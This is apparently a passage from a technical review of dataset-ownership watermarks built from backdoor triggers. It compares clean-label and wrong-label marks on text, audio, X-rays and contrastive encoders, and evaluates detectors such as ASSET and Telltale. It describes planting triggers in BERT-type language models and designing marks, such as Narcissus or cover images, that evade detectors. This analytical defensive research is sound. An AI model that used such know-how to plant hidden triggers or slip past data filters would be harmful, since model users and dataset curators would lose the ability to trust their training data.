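Text and audio reach 100% positive tests with 1% of the target class marked, while TinyImageNet needs 10%. Part of this gap arises because TinyImageNet's classes are small, so 1% of a class is only about five pictures. With roughly 50 marked examples, the success rate is 90% for film reviews, 47% for CIFAR-10 and 52% for TinyImageNet, and verification almost always works on all three. Text still has an advantage, perhaps because a stray word is either present or absent, which makes it easy for a language model to pick out.

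The TinyImageNet row also shows how sharply verification depends on the trigger's success rate. In the simplified version of this test described earlier, a trigger passes reliably only if it works on more than about 29% of inputs. The TinyImageNet trigger worked on 28.6%, which gave the owner an only slightly better than even chance of passing.

Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in every experiment, and by less than one point on images and audio even with 20% of the class marked.

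### When the user picks another architecture

In those experiments, the surrogate and the final model had the same architecture. Tang and colleagues also tried other architectures for the final model, with 10% of the class marked. On long film reviews, marks made with BERT succeeded 99.8% of the time on DistilBERT and 76.8% on RoBERTa, and every verification test was positive. But these three models are closely related. When Kirci and Gursoy used an LSTM as the surrogate for RoBERTa, their marks almost completely failed.

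Marks on images transferred less well between model architectures. Marks made with a ResNet succeeded on 88.3% of CIFAR-10 images for another ResNet, 34.2% for VGG and 28.5% for Inception. The share of positive tests fell from 100% for the ResNet to 65.5% for VGG and 58.0% for Inception.

More queries might let the VGG watermark pass the test. In the simplified calculation, a trigger with a 34.2% success rate passes about half the time with 200 queries and about 97% of the time with 1,000. The Inception rate is just below the 29% threshold, so in the same calculation more queries wouldn't help.

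### How hidden were the marks?

Tang and colleagues tested stealth in three ways. For text, they used a grammar checker and found that the tense trigger increased errors by less than 0.5%. This is weak evidence of whether a person would notice the trigger, since "will have been having" is grammatical but very rare in film reviews.

They also ran an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images and so rebuilds unusual ones badly. The third test ranked training examples by the probability a model assigned to their labels and flagged the lowest 1%. Its results were 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for TinyImageNet.

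It isn't clear what these percentages count. The formal definition is the share of the marks that the detector finds, but the description of the confidence test refers to the share of flagged examples that are marks. The marking rate for the test isn't stated either. If the owner marked 10% of one class, as in the transfer tests, the two readings give these counts:

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
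| Marks in the dataset | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) |
| Examples flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Marks caught, if the figure is the share of marks found | 17 | 1 or 2 |
| Marks caught, if the figure is the share of flagged examples | 17 | 29 |
| Marks caught by flagging at random | 5 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10 there were 500 marks, and the detector flagged 500 examples. It caught 17 marks and missed 483, so 3.4% is both the share of marks it caught and the share of flagged examples that were marks. That is more than three times the 1% expected from flagging at random, since marks are 1% of the data.

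On TinyImageNet, the detector found almost none of the marks under the first reading and 58% of them under the second. Even a perfect detector would score only 5% under the second reading, because at most 50 of the 1,000 flagged items could be marks. Tang and colleagues cite results below 5% as a sign of stealth, but under that reading such results would be very weak evidence of it.

The Caltech results favour the second reading. The autoencoder's figure there is 0.4%, but a tenth of a class is only about 12 pictures. Even if the figure pools three target classes and two triggers, that makes about 72 marked pictures, and finding one of them would give about 1.4%.

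The test also lacks a poisoned-label control. Tang and colleagues argue that data cleaning easily finds mislabelled examples, but they didn't run their own detectors on any, so the test can't show that clean labels hide a mark better. The model that did the ranking had learned the trigger, which they say explains its high confidence in the marked examples. A classifier trained only on clean data, like the filter of Tsipras and colleagues, might well flag the altered images.

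### Wrong labels on the same text

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, compared how many training examples a text trigger needs with incorrect and correct labels. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into film reviews from a larger version of SST-2, with 60,614 training examples, and trained BERT. Fewer than 300 mislabelled reviews gave a trigger success rate of 100%. With correct labels and no other change, they needed close to 3,000, or about 5% of the dataset.

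On emails labelled as spam or not spam, plain clean-label marks needed more than 10,000 examples to work. With that many, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%, which Gupta and Krishna attribute to an imbalance between the classes. Poisoned-label marks therefore have the same advantage over clean-label marks on text as on images when the trigger is plain.

Changing words before adding the trigger brings the number of clean-label marks needed closer to the number of mislabelled ones. Gupta and Krishna used an existing tool to find substitutions that mislead a RoBERTa surrogate, such as "extreme" for "extravagant", and then added the trigger. This cut the number of clean-label marks needed to as little as a fifth of the plain method's, with no loss of accuracy. Tang and colleagues got a 90% success rate by marking 0.5% of their smaller version of SST-2, about the same share as the 300 mislabelled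 reviews here.

The two kinds of watermark were about equally easy to suppress. ONION, a defence that deletes words which make a sentence read unnaturally, lowered the success rate on film reviews from 100% to 28.3% for poisoned-label watermarks and 31.2% for clean-label ones. It also lowered the model's accuracy from about 95% to below 60%, so few users would accept it.

An owner who uses wrong labels may need to mark very few examples. *Watermarking Text Data on Large Language Models for Dataset Copyright Protection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets individual writers mark their own texts with a trigger and a false label. On pairs of sentences from fiction, the method gave a positive result with 0.01% of the training set marked. The trigger success rate was 42.2%, well above the 9.6% that the test required.

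That threshold is too low. Liu and colleagues take the base rate from the pretrained model before fine-tuning, where it is near zero. But the fine-tuned model classifies only about 81% of ordinary pairs correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the two wrong classes, an unmarked model would give the target class about 9.4% of the time. In more than half of all tests, it would then reach three hits in 30 queries, which is enough for a positive result. A threshold of seven hits would reduce these false positives to about 2% of tests, and a trigger that works 42.2% of the time would still pass easily. So the tiny marking rate may well be sufficient with a higher threshold.

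All these methods need a classification label. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) points out that the method of Liu and colleagues doesn't extend easily to other kinds of text data. Owners of such texts can have a language model rephrase them to add a statistical watermark, which needs no label.

### Sound beyond spoken digits

AudioMNIST is an easy test, with ten spoken digits and a fairly small network. In *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2025) tested a modern transformer network on harder data, including environmental sounds. The owner creates ten artificial sounds called keys, gives each a random label, and slightly alters 1% of the real recordings so that training on them also teaches a model the keys' labels. The real recordings keep their correct labels and have no trigger added.

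On spoken commands, the best p-value was 10⁻²⁵, with no measurable loss of accuracy. That figure pools five trained models, whereas an owner usually has one suspect model. The user's model also had the same architecture as the surrogate, so these results don't show whether the audio marks transfer between architectures, a problem that weakened the image marks. The alterations were very quiet, but Bouaziz and colleagues could hear artefacts in some recordings.

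Speaker verification, where a system checks whether a voice matches an enrolled person, doesn't fit the usual scheme. The training labels are speakers' names, but customers later enrol people unknown to the dataset owner, so there is no target class to test. In *CBW*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) first tried adding one trigger to recordings and relabelling them with random speakers. On TIMIT, a speech dataset with 630 speakers, the trigger gained acceptance in at most 24% of trials with one enrolled speaker. In an earlier experiment on other data, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent) rose from 12.0% to 21.1%.

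Their solution groups similar training speakers into 20 clusters and adds a different faint tone to 15% of the recordings in each. The recordings apparently keep their speakers' labels. To test a system, the owner plays all 20 tones and compares its responses with those to 20 real voices from unenrolled speakers. On TIMIT, the marked systems accepted at least one tone in 55% to 81% of trials, depending on the network. Every marked model tested positive, and all the controls tested negative.

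Here the version without random labels performs better, but it also has 20 triggers instead of one, so the labels may not be the reason. For one network, the equal error rate nearly doubled, from 2.8% to 5.5%, although Li and colleagues describe increases of up to about three points as moderate.

### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so each image has a list of labels, each marked present or absent. The scans are often more than 2,000 pixels a side, but models usually train on much smaller copies. A fine watermark pattern can disappear when the user shrinks the image.

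*X-Mark* (February 2026) describes a clean-label watermark for this case and tests it on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. The target label is "No Finding", given to scans with none of the listed conditions. As in SSCL-BW, a generator network learns to alter scans so that a surrogate model fails to predict the target label on scans that have it and predicts it on scans that don't.

The method adds a saliency map and another loss to that design. The saliency map shows which regions of the image most affect the surrogate's output, and it steers the changes towards the chest. The loss separates each image into coarse and fine detail and penalises changes at each level, which discourages fine patterns that resizing would destroy.

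The stated marking rate is 10%, but it isn't clear whether that is a share of the dataset or of the images with the target label. LPIPS measures visible difference for SSCL-BW, and a lower score is better.

| Watermark | Labels | Benign accuracy (%) | Trigger success rate (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.89 | – | – |
| BadNets | wrong | 80.69 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Blended | wrong | 83.23 | 97.31 | 0.003 |
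| WaNet | wrong | 82.48 | 16.81 | 0.004 |
| UBW-P | wrong | 84.28 | 22.45 | 0.009 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 80.69 | 100 | 0.009 |
| SSCL-BW | correct | 82.93 | 100 | 0.023 |
| X-Mark | correct | 84.88 | 100 | 0.020 |

Wrong labels have no advantage on X-rays. The label-consistent attack, which keeps the correct labels and nearly failed on ImageNet, works as well as BadNets, which changes them. One explanation in the paper is that X-rays look so alike that a model readily learns a shortcut. Resizing the images removes WaNet's slight warping.

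Every accuracy in the table is a whole number of images out of 668, so X-Mark's apparent three-point gain is 20 images. A difference of that size can easily arise from chance in training and testing. The two new parts did not affect verification, which had a 100% success rate with or without them. They are meant to make the marks less conspicuous, and the evidence for that is a slightly lower LPIPS than SSCL-BW and some example images. Radiologists did not assess the marks.

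The controls are less reassuring than the success rates. With 100 scans and a margin of 0.25, the tests gave these results:

| Model and watermark | SSCL-BW: average rise in target probability (p-value) | X-Mark: average rise in target probability (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model, real watermark | 0.871 (10⁻⁶⁰) | 0.838 (10⁻⁵³) |
| Marked model, unrelated watermark | −0.0004 (1.0) | −0.0005 (1.0) |
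| Unmarked model, real watermark | 0.293 (0.058) | 0.256 (0.41) |

For both methods, the unmarked model's average response is above the margin. The tests are negative only because 100 scans leave some uncertainty about the average. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, testing more scans would lead to an innocent developer being accused, at about 110 scans for SSCL-BW and roughly 5,000 for X-Mark.

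The 12% reduction is in the average response, although *X-Mark* reports it as a reduction in the probability of false positives. Unmarked models hardly reacted to SSCL-BW's alterations on photographs, but they do react on X-rays, probably because the generator's changes resemble features any X-ray model learns. A margin of about 0.5 would separate the marked and unmarked models here, but the owner would first have to measure the response of many other unmarked models.

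This also makes the robustness results harder to interpret. The success rate was 100% on four architectures, held up in models trained on images as small as 128 by 128 pixels, and didn't change when the user pruned up to 98% of the last convolutional layer. Some of that persistence may come from a reaction that unmarked models also show. The success rate was high even with only 0.01% of the data marked, which the paper attributes to this sensitivity.

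### Planting a mark without labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, without any labels. The user makes two random crops of each image, often with changed colours, and trains the encoder to give the two views similar features. A common version uses the loss

−log [ exp(s(z₁, z₂)/T) / ( exp(s(z₁, z₂)/T) + Σ exp(s(z₁, zₖ)/T) ) ]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the features of two views of the same image, the zₖ are the features of other images, s is the cosine similarity, and T controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls as z₁ and z₂ move closer together and away from the zₖ. The user can later train a small classifier on top of the encoder with a modest number of labelled images.

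The distinction between clean-label and poisoned-label marks doesn't apply to unlabelled images, so the owner has to build the association inside the image. A May 2026 study by Dai and colleagues compared six attacks that do this. SSL-Backdoor pastes a patch onto images of one class, so both crops of an image tend to contain the patch and features of that class. CTRL adds a faint frequency pattern. BLTO trains a generator to make alterations that move an image's features towards the target class, and keeps updating a surrogate encoder on the marked data.

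Noisy Alignment joins two pictures side by side, one from the target class and an unrelated one with the trigger on it. When one crop falls on each half, the encoder learns to treat the trigger and the target class as the same thing. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to a wrong label, since it ties the trigger to content that doesn't match.

Dai and colleagues marked 1% of CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class and trained encoders with four algorithms. SimCLR and MoCo v2 use the loss above, while BYOL and SimSiam only pull matching views together.

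| Attack | Trigger success rate on CIFAR-10 | On ImageNet100 (100 classes, larger images) |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder | about 10% (chance) | not tested |
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% to 39% | near chance |
| CTRL | 98% SimCLR, 93% SimSiam, 66% BYOL, 10% MoCo v2 | near chance |
| BLTO | 91% to 93% | about 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | about 85% on MoCo v2, near 100% on the others |

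PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder also combine images, but they assume that the target class is absent from the unlabelled data. In this test the data included the target class, trucks, and thousands of ordinary truck images outweighed the association.

The owner still needs some labels, because every method that worked requires them to recognise a number of examples of one class in the otherwise unlabelled collection. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, equivalent to a tenth of the truck class.

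### Measuring how tightly the outputs cluster

An owner who tests an encoder may not know what classes the user's final model will have, so counting hits on a target class often isn't possible. Dai and colleagues instead measure how alike the outputs are. The owner sends n varied images and calculates the average similarity over all pairs:

S = (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

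where xᵢ is the output for image i. The owner then repeats this with the trigger on every image to get S′. The density measure is the difference Δ = S′ − S. Ordinary images of different things have scattered outputs, while a learned trigger draws them together. A t-test then checks whether Δ exceeds a margin τ.

The same formula works with an encoder's features, a classifier's probabilities or its labels alone. Two labels have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so S is the share of pairs with the same label. If ordinary images spread evenly over ten classes, S is about 0.10. If the trigger sends 40% of images to one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, S′ is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and Δ is 0.10. An owner can therefore detect a fairly weak trigger without knowing which class it favours.

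For each method and dataset, Dai and colleagues tested four marked models, one per algorithm, and 12 unmarked ones. The table gives the lowest Δ among the marked models and then the highest among the unmarked ones. A single margin can separate the two groups only if the first number is larger.

| Method and marked dataset | Features | Probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.054 / 0.055 | 0.033 / 0.066 | 0.032 / 0.034 |
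| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.007 / 0.011 | 0.002 / 0.030 | 0.002 / 0.074 |
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 0.074 / 0.044 | 0.140 / 0.038 | 0.114 / 0.111 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.136 / 0.103 | 0.354 / 0.098 | −0.211 / 0.131 |
| BLTO, ImageNet100 | 0.110 / 0.119 | 0.063 / 0.079 | −0.202 / 0.104 |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet100 | 0.144 / 0.047 | 0.193 / 0.083 | 0.004 / 0.020 |

Noisy Alignment separates marked from unmarked models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 when the owner can see features or probabilities. BLTO does so only on CIFAR-10. CTRL fails there because its marked MoCo v2 model does not stand out, although its other three marked models clearly do. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL produce almost no signal on ImageNet100.

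Some of the recommended margins are too optimistic. Dai and colleagues suggest a margin between 0.10 and 0.12 for BLTO's features on ImageNet100, but three of the 12 unmarked models have a Δ above 0.10, and a margin of 0.12 misses one of the four marked models.

The results from labels alone are unreliable. A trigger that sends 90% of images to one class should give a Δ of about 0.7, but BLTO's is between 0.11 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 despite success rates above 90%. The labels may come from a different classifier than the success rates. The results from probabilities also contain at least one misprint. An unmarked model has a Δ of −3.54, but a difference between average similarities of probabilities can't go below −1. This misprint doesn't affect the table above, which uses the highest values for unmarked models.

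Even perfect separation wouldn't establish a low error rate with so few models. If none of 12 independent unmarked models tests positive, the false-accusation rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If all four marked models are detected, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. The unmarked models were trained on different datasets, such as ImageNet100 when CIFAR-10 was the marked one, so some of the difference may come from the dataset itself. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 without the marks would be a better control.

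The marks often survived fine-tuning for another task. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the marked CIFAR-10 encoders on two other image sets and recalculated Δ from the probabilities. BLTO's values rose from 0.14–0.20 to 0.17–0.43, and Noisy Alignment's stayed above 0.27. CTRL's fell from at least 0.26 to at most 0.12 on the three algorithms where it had worked. They did not test unmarked encoders fine-tuned in the same way, so the right margin for the new tasks is unknown.

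Noisy Alignment, the strongest mark, is also the easiest to see. On SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, its images score 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet100, compared with 0.95 and 0.83 for BLTO. Marked encoders were about as accurate as unmarked ones, except when SSL-Backdoor was used with SimSiam on ImageNet100, where accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 48.6% to 40.5%.

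*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs no marks, so an owner can use it for images already released unmarked. The test relies on an encoder representing images it trained on differently from new ones. For instance, two altered views of a training image tend to have more similar features than two altered views of a new image. Dai and colleagues object that this test has no secret trigger, so someone other than the owner could run it and claim the dataset.

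## Can a dataset user find the marked samples?

A user who downloads a marked dataset can compare each example's label with its content, look for visible traces of alteration, or train a model and watch how the examples behave. Correct labels protect marked examples only from the first of these checks. In published tests, software found the older clean-label marks about as easily as mislabelled ones, and sometimes more easily. The main exception is Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, which most detectors miss.

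Most of this evidence comes from studies of attacks, in which the user wants to remove sabotage from the data. Much of it should also apply to watermarks, because many of them alter the data in the same ways.

### Wrong labels among ordinary mistakes

If the owner has mislabelled 1% of the examples, a user who looks at 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the owner has mislabelled only 0.05%, the user has to look at about 6,000 for the same chance. Finding one wrong label is weak evidence of a watermark, because ordinary datasets contain many.

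Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated the share of wrong labels in several datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Their software flagged examples whose labels a model gave a low probability, and paid workers checked them. The estimates were 0.54% for the CIFAR-10 test images, 2.9% for the IMDB film reviews and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation images.

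If the CIFAR-10 training images have the same error rate, about 270 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. An owner who mislabels 1% of the images adds 500 more, which nearly triples the total. The roughly 75 mislabelled images that Tsipras and colleagues needed would stand out less. On ImageNet, even a 1% marking rate is far below the natural error rate. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker whose wrong labels are discovered can dismiss them as noise.

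These totals make the marks look better hidden than they are, because a targeted watermark puts all its wrong labels in one class. If the 270 natural errors were spread evenly, only 27 of them would be in the class "dog", and 75 marks would nearly quadruple that number. Natural errors also tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so a user who found ships labeled "dog" would have more reason to suspect a watermark.

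Label-checking software has the same weakness as Tang and colleagues' confidence test. A model that has learned the trigger assigns high probability to the marked labels. Training the model on one part of the dataset and checking the labels of the rest doesn't help if both parts contain marks. Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem by training their filter only on clean images.

LABOR, the method of Luo and colleagues, avoids it by classifying the images a second time without using the labels. It trains a classifier in the ordinary way and separately groups the same images by appearance. A person looks at up to 20 images from each group and names the group after the majority. If 80% of the images are in the right group, looking at 15 from a group gives the right name 99.6% of the time, by the same binomial calculation used for counting hits.

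A mislabelled cat image with the trigger should be grouped with other cat images, while the classifier predicts that it is a dog. LABOR flags every image whose group doesn't match the classifier's prediction.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the whole dataset marked by a white square, removing the images LABOR flagged lowered the trigger success rate from 99.67% to 11.70% and benign accuracy by 0.3 points. But LABOR flagged 5,253 images, of which at most 500 carried the mark. On 200 ImageNet classes, where the grouping was right only 70% of the time, it removed 28,579 of 100,000 images.

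LABOR also worked at marking rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, and on audio and text. But Luo and colleagues don't report what share of the marked samples it caught, and some of their counts are hard to reconcile. On MNIST, the classifier was 99.8% accurate and the grouping was 82.5% accurate. If those rates hold for the training images, the two must disagree on at least 17% of them, or more than 10,000 images, yet LABOR removed only 6,128.

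Luo and colleagues say that LABOR doesn't work on clean-label marks. A marked image of a dog with the right label is grouped with the other dogs, and the classifier also classifies it as a dog, so there is no disagreement to flag. Their claim may be too pessimistic for label-consistent marks, since a dog altered to resemble a cat might end up in the wrong group.

### Visible patterns

Clean-label marks are not generally harder to see than poisoned-label marks. An owner who uses poisoned labels can choose a trigger that people don't notice, such as WaNet's slight warping, while one who uses clean labels often has to alter the content as well as add a trigger. A white square is easy to see either way. Methods that leave the trigger out of the published images, such as Sleeper Agent, avoid the repeated pattern but still change the pixels.

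A dataset user may also see a pattern without recognising it as a mark. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues used a hat as the trigger, pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and keeping the labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any image as a cat when a hat was added to it.

Some triggers work without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures pushes models towards "deer". If the cats in a dataset wear hats, a detector can't tell from the data alone whether someone planted the hats as a trigger or the cats happened to be wearing them. The paper therefore argues that every detector must assume something about natural images or about the trigger, and will fail when that assumption is wrong.

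No detector can therefore guarantee to find every possible watermark, but detection can still work in practice because most published triggers look nothing like natural features such as hats. The argument applies to both clean-label and poisoned-label watermarks, although a natural-looking trigger is less useful if a wrong label draws attention to the image.

### Outliers inside the network

A common assumption is that marked examples look unusual to a model trained on them. Spectral Signatures, one of the standard detectors, takes all the examples with one label and computes their features φ. It finds the direction v in which these features vary most, then scores each example by its distance from the class average μ in that direction:

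score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ) · v)²

The examples with the highest scores are suspected of being marked. Another detector, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and checks whether either looks unusual.

Both depend on the marked examples forming a separate group. If the marked examples make up a share ε of a class, and their average lies a distance D from the average of the rest, they add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. For 500 mislabelled cats among 5,000 dogs, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.083. For 25 marked dogs in a class of 5,000, it is about 0.005, so D would have to be about four times as large to add the same variance.

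A correct label should also make D smaller, because marked dogs share features with other dogs. This is the usual reason for expecting clean-label marks to blend in. But a label-consistent mark alters the dogs so that the model has to identify them by the trigger, as it does with mislabelled cats. This alteration may also make the marked dogs easier to find.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested detection more broadly than the other papers here, with 56 combinations of attack and training method. The table shows the share of marked CIFAR-10 images that seven earlier detectors and the paper's own detector, ASSET, each caught when the model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

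| Attack | Labels | Marking rate (share of whole dataset) | Seven earlier detectors: average (%) | Seven earlier detectors: range (%) | ASSET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | wrong | 5% | 83.8 | 25.4–99.0 | 99.5 |
| Blended | wrong | 5% | 77.4 | 17.3–99.8 | 100 |
| WaNet | wrong | 10% | 31.6 | 0.6–95.8 | 90.7 |
| ISSBA | wrong | 1% | 55.0 | 0–96.6 | 95.6 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 1% | 92.8 | 80.2–100 | 96.2 |
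| Sleeper Agent | correct | 1% | 80.6 | 63.4–99.4 | 96.6 |
| Narcissus | correct | 0.05% | 1.7 | 0–12.0 | 92.0 |

The earlier detectors did best on the label-consistent attack. Apart from Narcissus, they did worst on WaNet, which uses wrong labels. The type of trigger therefore seems to matter more than the label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), takes a similar view. It reports that many standard defences handle a reusable patch but struggle with triggers that differ from image to image.

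Narcissus evaded detection almost completely. Pan and colleagues say its optimised trigger contains features as robust as the natural features of the target class. The network may therefore process a marked dog as a normal or even very typical dog, which would keep D small.

However, Narcissus also had by far the fewest marks, 25 images, and a low marking rate makes any mark harder to find. Pan and colleagues also ran BadNets and Blended with 25 images, which allows a fairer comparison. Six of the earlier detectors, all except one called confusion training, checked the 25 marked images in each test, giving 150 chances to catch a mark. They caught 41 BadNets marks, 11 Blended marks and 3 Narcissus marks. Much of the failure on Narcissus therefore comes from the small number of marks.

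Confusion training gives the clearest evidence that the attack itself is also harder to detect. It caught 24 of the 25 BadNets images and 23 of the Blended ones, but none of the Narcissus images. The method trains a model on the dataset together with randomly labelled clean images, which stop the model from learning ordinary features but still let it learn a separate trigger. It cannot isolate a trigger that is tangled up with the features of the class.

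### What remains after an imperfect filter

A watermark can still work after a detector finds most of the marked images. Spectral Signatures caught 95.6% of the BadNets images, but a new model trained with the 109 it missed had a trigger success rate of 48.4%. With the 99 label-consistent images it missed, the rate was 10.6%. This fits the earlier finding that a model can learn a plain trigger from fewer mislabelled examples than correctly labelled ones.

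The advantage isn't universal, since 99 leftover ISSBA images, also mislabelled, gave a success rate of only 14.0%. In the same set of results, a detector called Spectre removed all but one of the 500 label-consistent images, yet the reported success rate afterwards was 100%, which looks like a misprint.

Pan and colleagues count a defence as successful if the trigger success rate falls below 20%. That cutoff makes sense for an attack, but a watermark can still be useful below it. After the Beatrix detector filtered the ISSBA data, the trigger worked 17.0% of the time. The test described earlier, with 100 queries, a 5% base rate and a threshold of 12 hits, would give a positive result for such a trigger about 93% of the time.

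### Looking for the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* makes its own assumption explicit: the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples also have it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more training example with the feature changes the model. To estimate this for features that nobody has identified, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training image affected the predictions for every other. Marked images reinforce one another strongly, so the method searches for a group that does so.

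In the table, accuracy on triggered inputs is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with the trigger added. The detection score is the probability, in per cent, that a random marked image ranks as more suspicious than a random unmarked one, so random guessing would score 50.

| Attack | Marking rate (share of whole dataset) | Accuracy on triggered inputs (%) | Trigger success rate (%) | Detection score | Success after Spectral Signatures (%) | Success after the new method (%) |
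|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-label | 1.5% | 19.90 | 87.94 | 94.3 | 73.78 | 0.81 |
| Poisoned-label | 5% | 12.92 | 96.38 | 92.25 | 95.40 | 1.44 |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 75.58 | 15.66 | 93.4 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 41.89 | 58.57 | 93.2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Plain trigger, correct labels | 5% | 71.68 | 26.09 | 91.1 | 9.17 | 3.56 |
| Plain trigger, correct labels | 10% | 52.08 | 50.62 | 95.5 | 24.72 | 3.42 |

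At a marking rate of 1.5%, the clean-label trigger was much weaker than the poisoned-label one but almost as easy to detect with this method. Spectral Signatures worked better on the label-consistent marks than on the poisoned-label ones, as it did in the comparison of leftover images above.

The lowest detection scores, 74.4 and 80.2, were for a second poisoned-label trigger that isn't in the table, so wrong labels don't always make marked samples easy to detect either.

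The method is imprecise and needs a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores. At a 1.5% marking rate, at least 4,250 of the removed images were unmarked. Benign accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the poisoned-label marks and 3.1 with the clean-label ones. Each network was small and took less than a minute to train, but training all of them took about a day on 16 graphics cards.

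The marking rate can also break the assumption. With 5% of the images mislabelled, a random half of the dataset already contained so many marks that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% solved the problem, but the researchers found this by checking the known marked images, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

### Pushing marked and unmarked examples apart

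ASSET makes marked images stand out rather than relying on them to do so by themselves. The user needs a small set of clean images, 1,000 in these tests, but not their labels. The user trains a detector network to lower a loss on the clean images and raise a loss on the published dataset. These two effects roughly cancel out for unmarked images in the dataset, because they resemble the clean ones. Only the second effect applies to marked images, so their loss should end up higher.

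When few images are marked, the unmarked images dominate the second step and the difference becomes too small. ASSET therefore adds an inner step that selects the most suspicious images and raises the loss only on those. This let it catch 23 of the 25 Narcissus images while wrongly flagging 0.34% of the rest. Removing the flagged images reduced the trigger success rate from 99.7% to 9.68%.

The clean images are harder for a dataset user to get than they were in the tests. Pan and colleagues took theirs from the CIFAR-10 test set, which closely matches the training data. If an owner publishes only the marked version of a unique collection, the user may have no matching images that are known to be clean. If the user takes images from elsewhere, ordinary differences between the two sources might look suspicious.

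ASSET remained effective when Pan and colleagues varied the marking rate from 0.05% to 50%, missing at most 17 images. But they varied the rate only for BadNets and Blended, both poisoned-label attacks. In the main comparison they tested each clean-label attack at a single rate, so the results don't show how ASSET's detection of clean-label marks changes as an owner marks more or fewer examples.

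### Following the loss during training

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues describe Telltale, a detector that needs no clean images. It records the loss on each training example over many passes through the data. The model learns different things from marked and unmarked examples, so their losses may fluctuate differently even when the averages overlap.

The marked images usually had a lower loss than the others when the mark was a white square with wrong labels, but a higher loss with Narcissus. A detector that looks only for unusually low losses therefore fails on Narcissus. Telltale instead breaks the later part of each loss record into its component frequencies and looks for records that don't fit the main group.

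Gao and colleagues compared it with ASSET and confusion training on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the share of marked images caught, then the share of unmarked images wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | ASSET (%) | Confusion training (%) | Telltale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, correct labels, 0.05% of dataset marked | 90.72 / 1.46 | 12.00 / 8.31 | 95.52 / 0.61 |
| Patch that works on one source class, wrong labels, 2% marked | 73.38 / 37.52 | 96.80 / 2.35 | 97.55 / 0.45 |
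| Blended trigger designed to evade detectors, wrong labels, 0.3% marked | 65.34 / 24.61 | 93.45 / 4.90 | 95.33 / 1.97 |
| No marks | – / 37.02 | – / 6.59 | – / 1.24 |

The second and third datasets also contain "cover" images, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels. A model trained on them learns that the trigger doesn't always indicate the target class, which makes the mislabelled images harder to separate from the rest. ASSET did much worse on these poisoned-label marks than on Narcissus. An owner willing to use wrong labels can evidently make a watermark that is hard for ASSET to find, although the cover images also limit or weaken the trigger.

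Telltale caught 95.33% of the marks in the third row, 94.65% on spoken digits and 95.44% on a set of short questions, all slightly below the 95.52% that the paper's summary gives as the lowest detection rate in any of its tests. These differences hardly affect the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that Narcissus was the only clean-label attack tested. The experiments that varied the marking rate from 0.5% to 5% used BadNets, and Telltale caught at least 98.30% of the marks at each rate.

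Of the two detectors that can find Narcissus, only ASSET has independent support. Gao and colleagues measured a detection rate of 90.72% for ASSET, close to the 92.0% that Pan and colleagues reported. Telltale's result comes only from its developers.

#### Does a flag mean there is a watermark?

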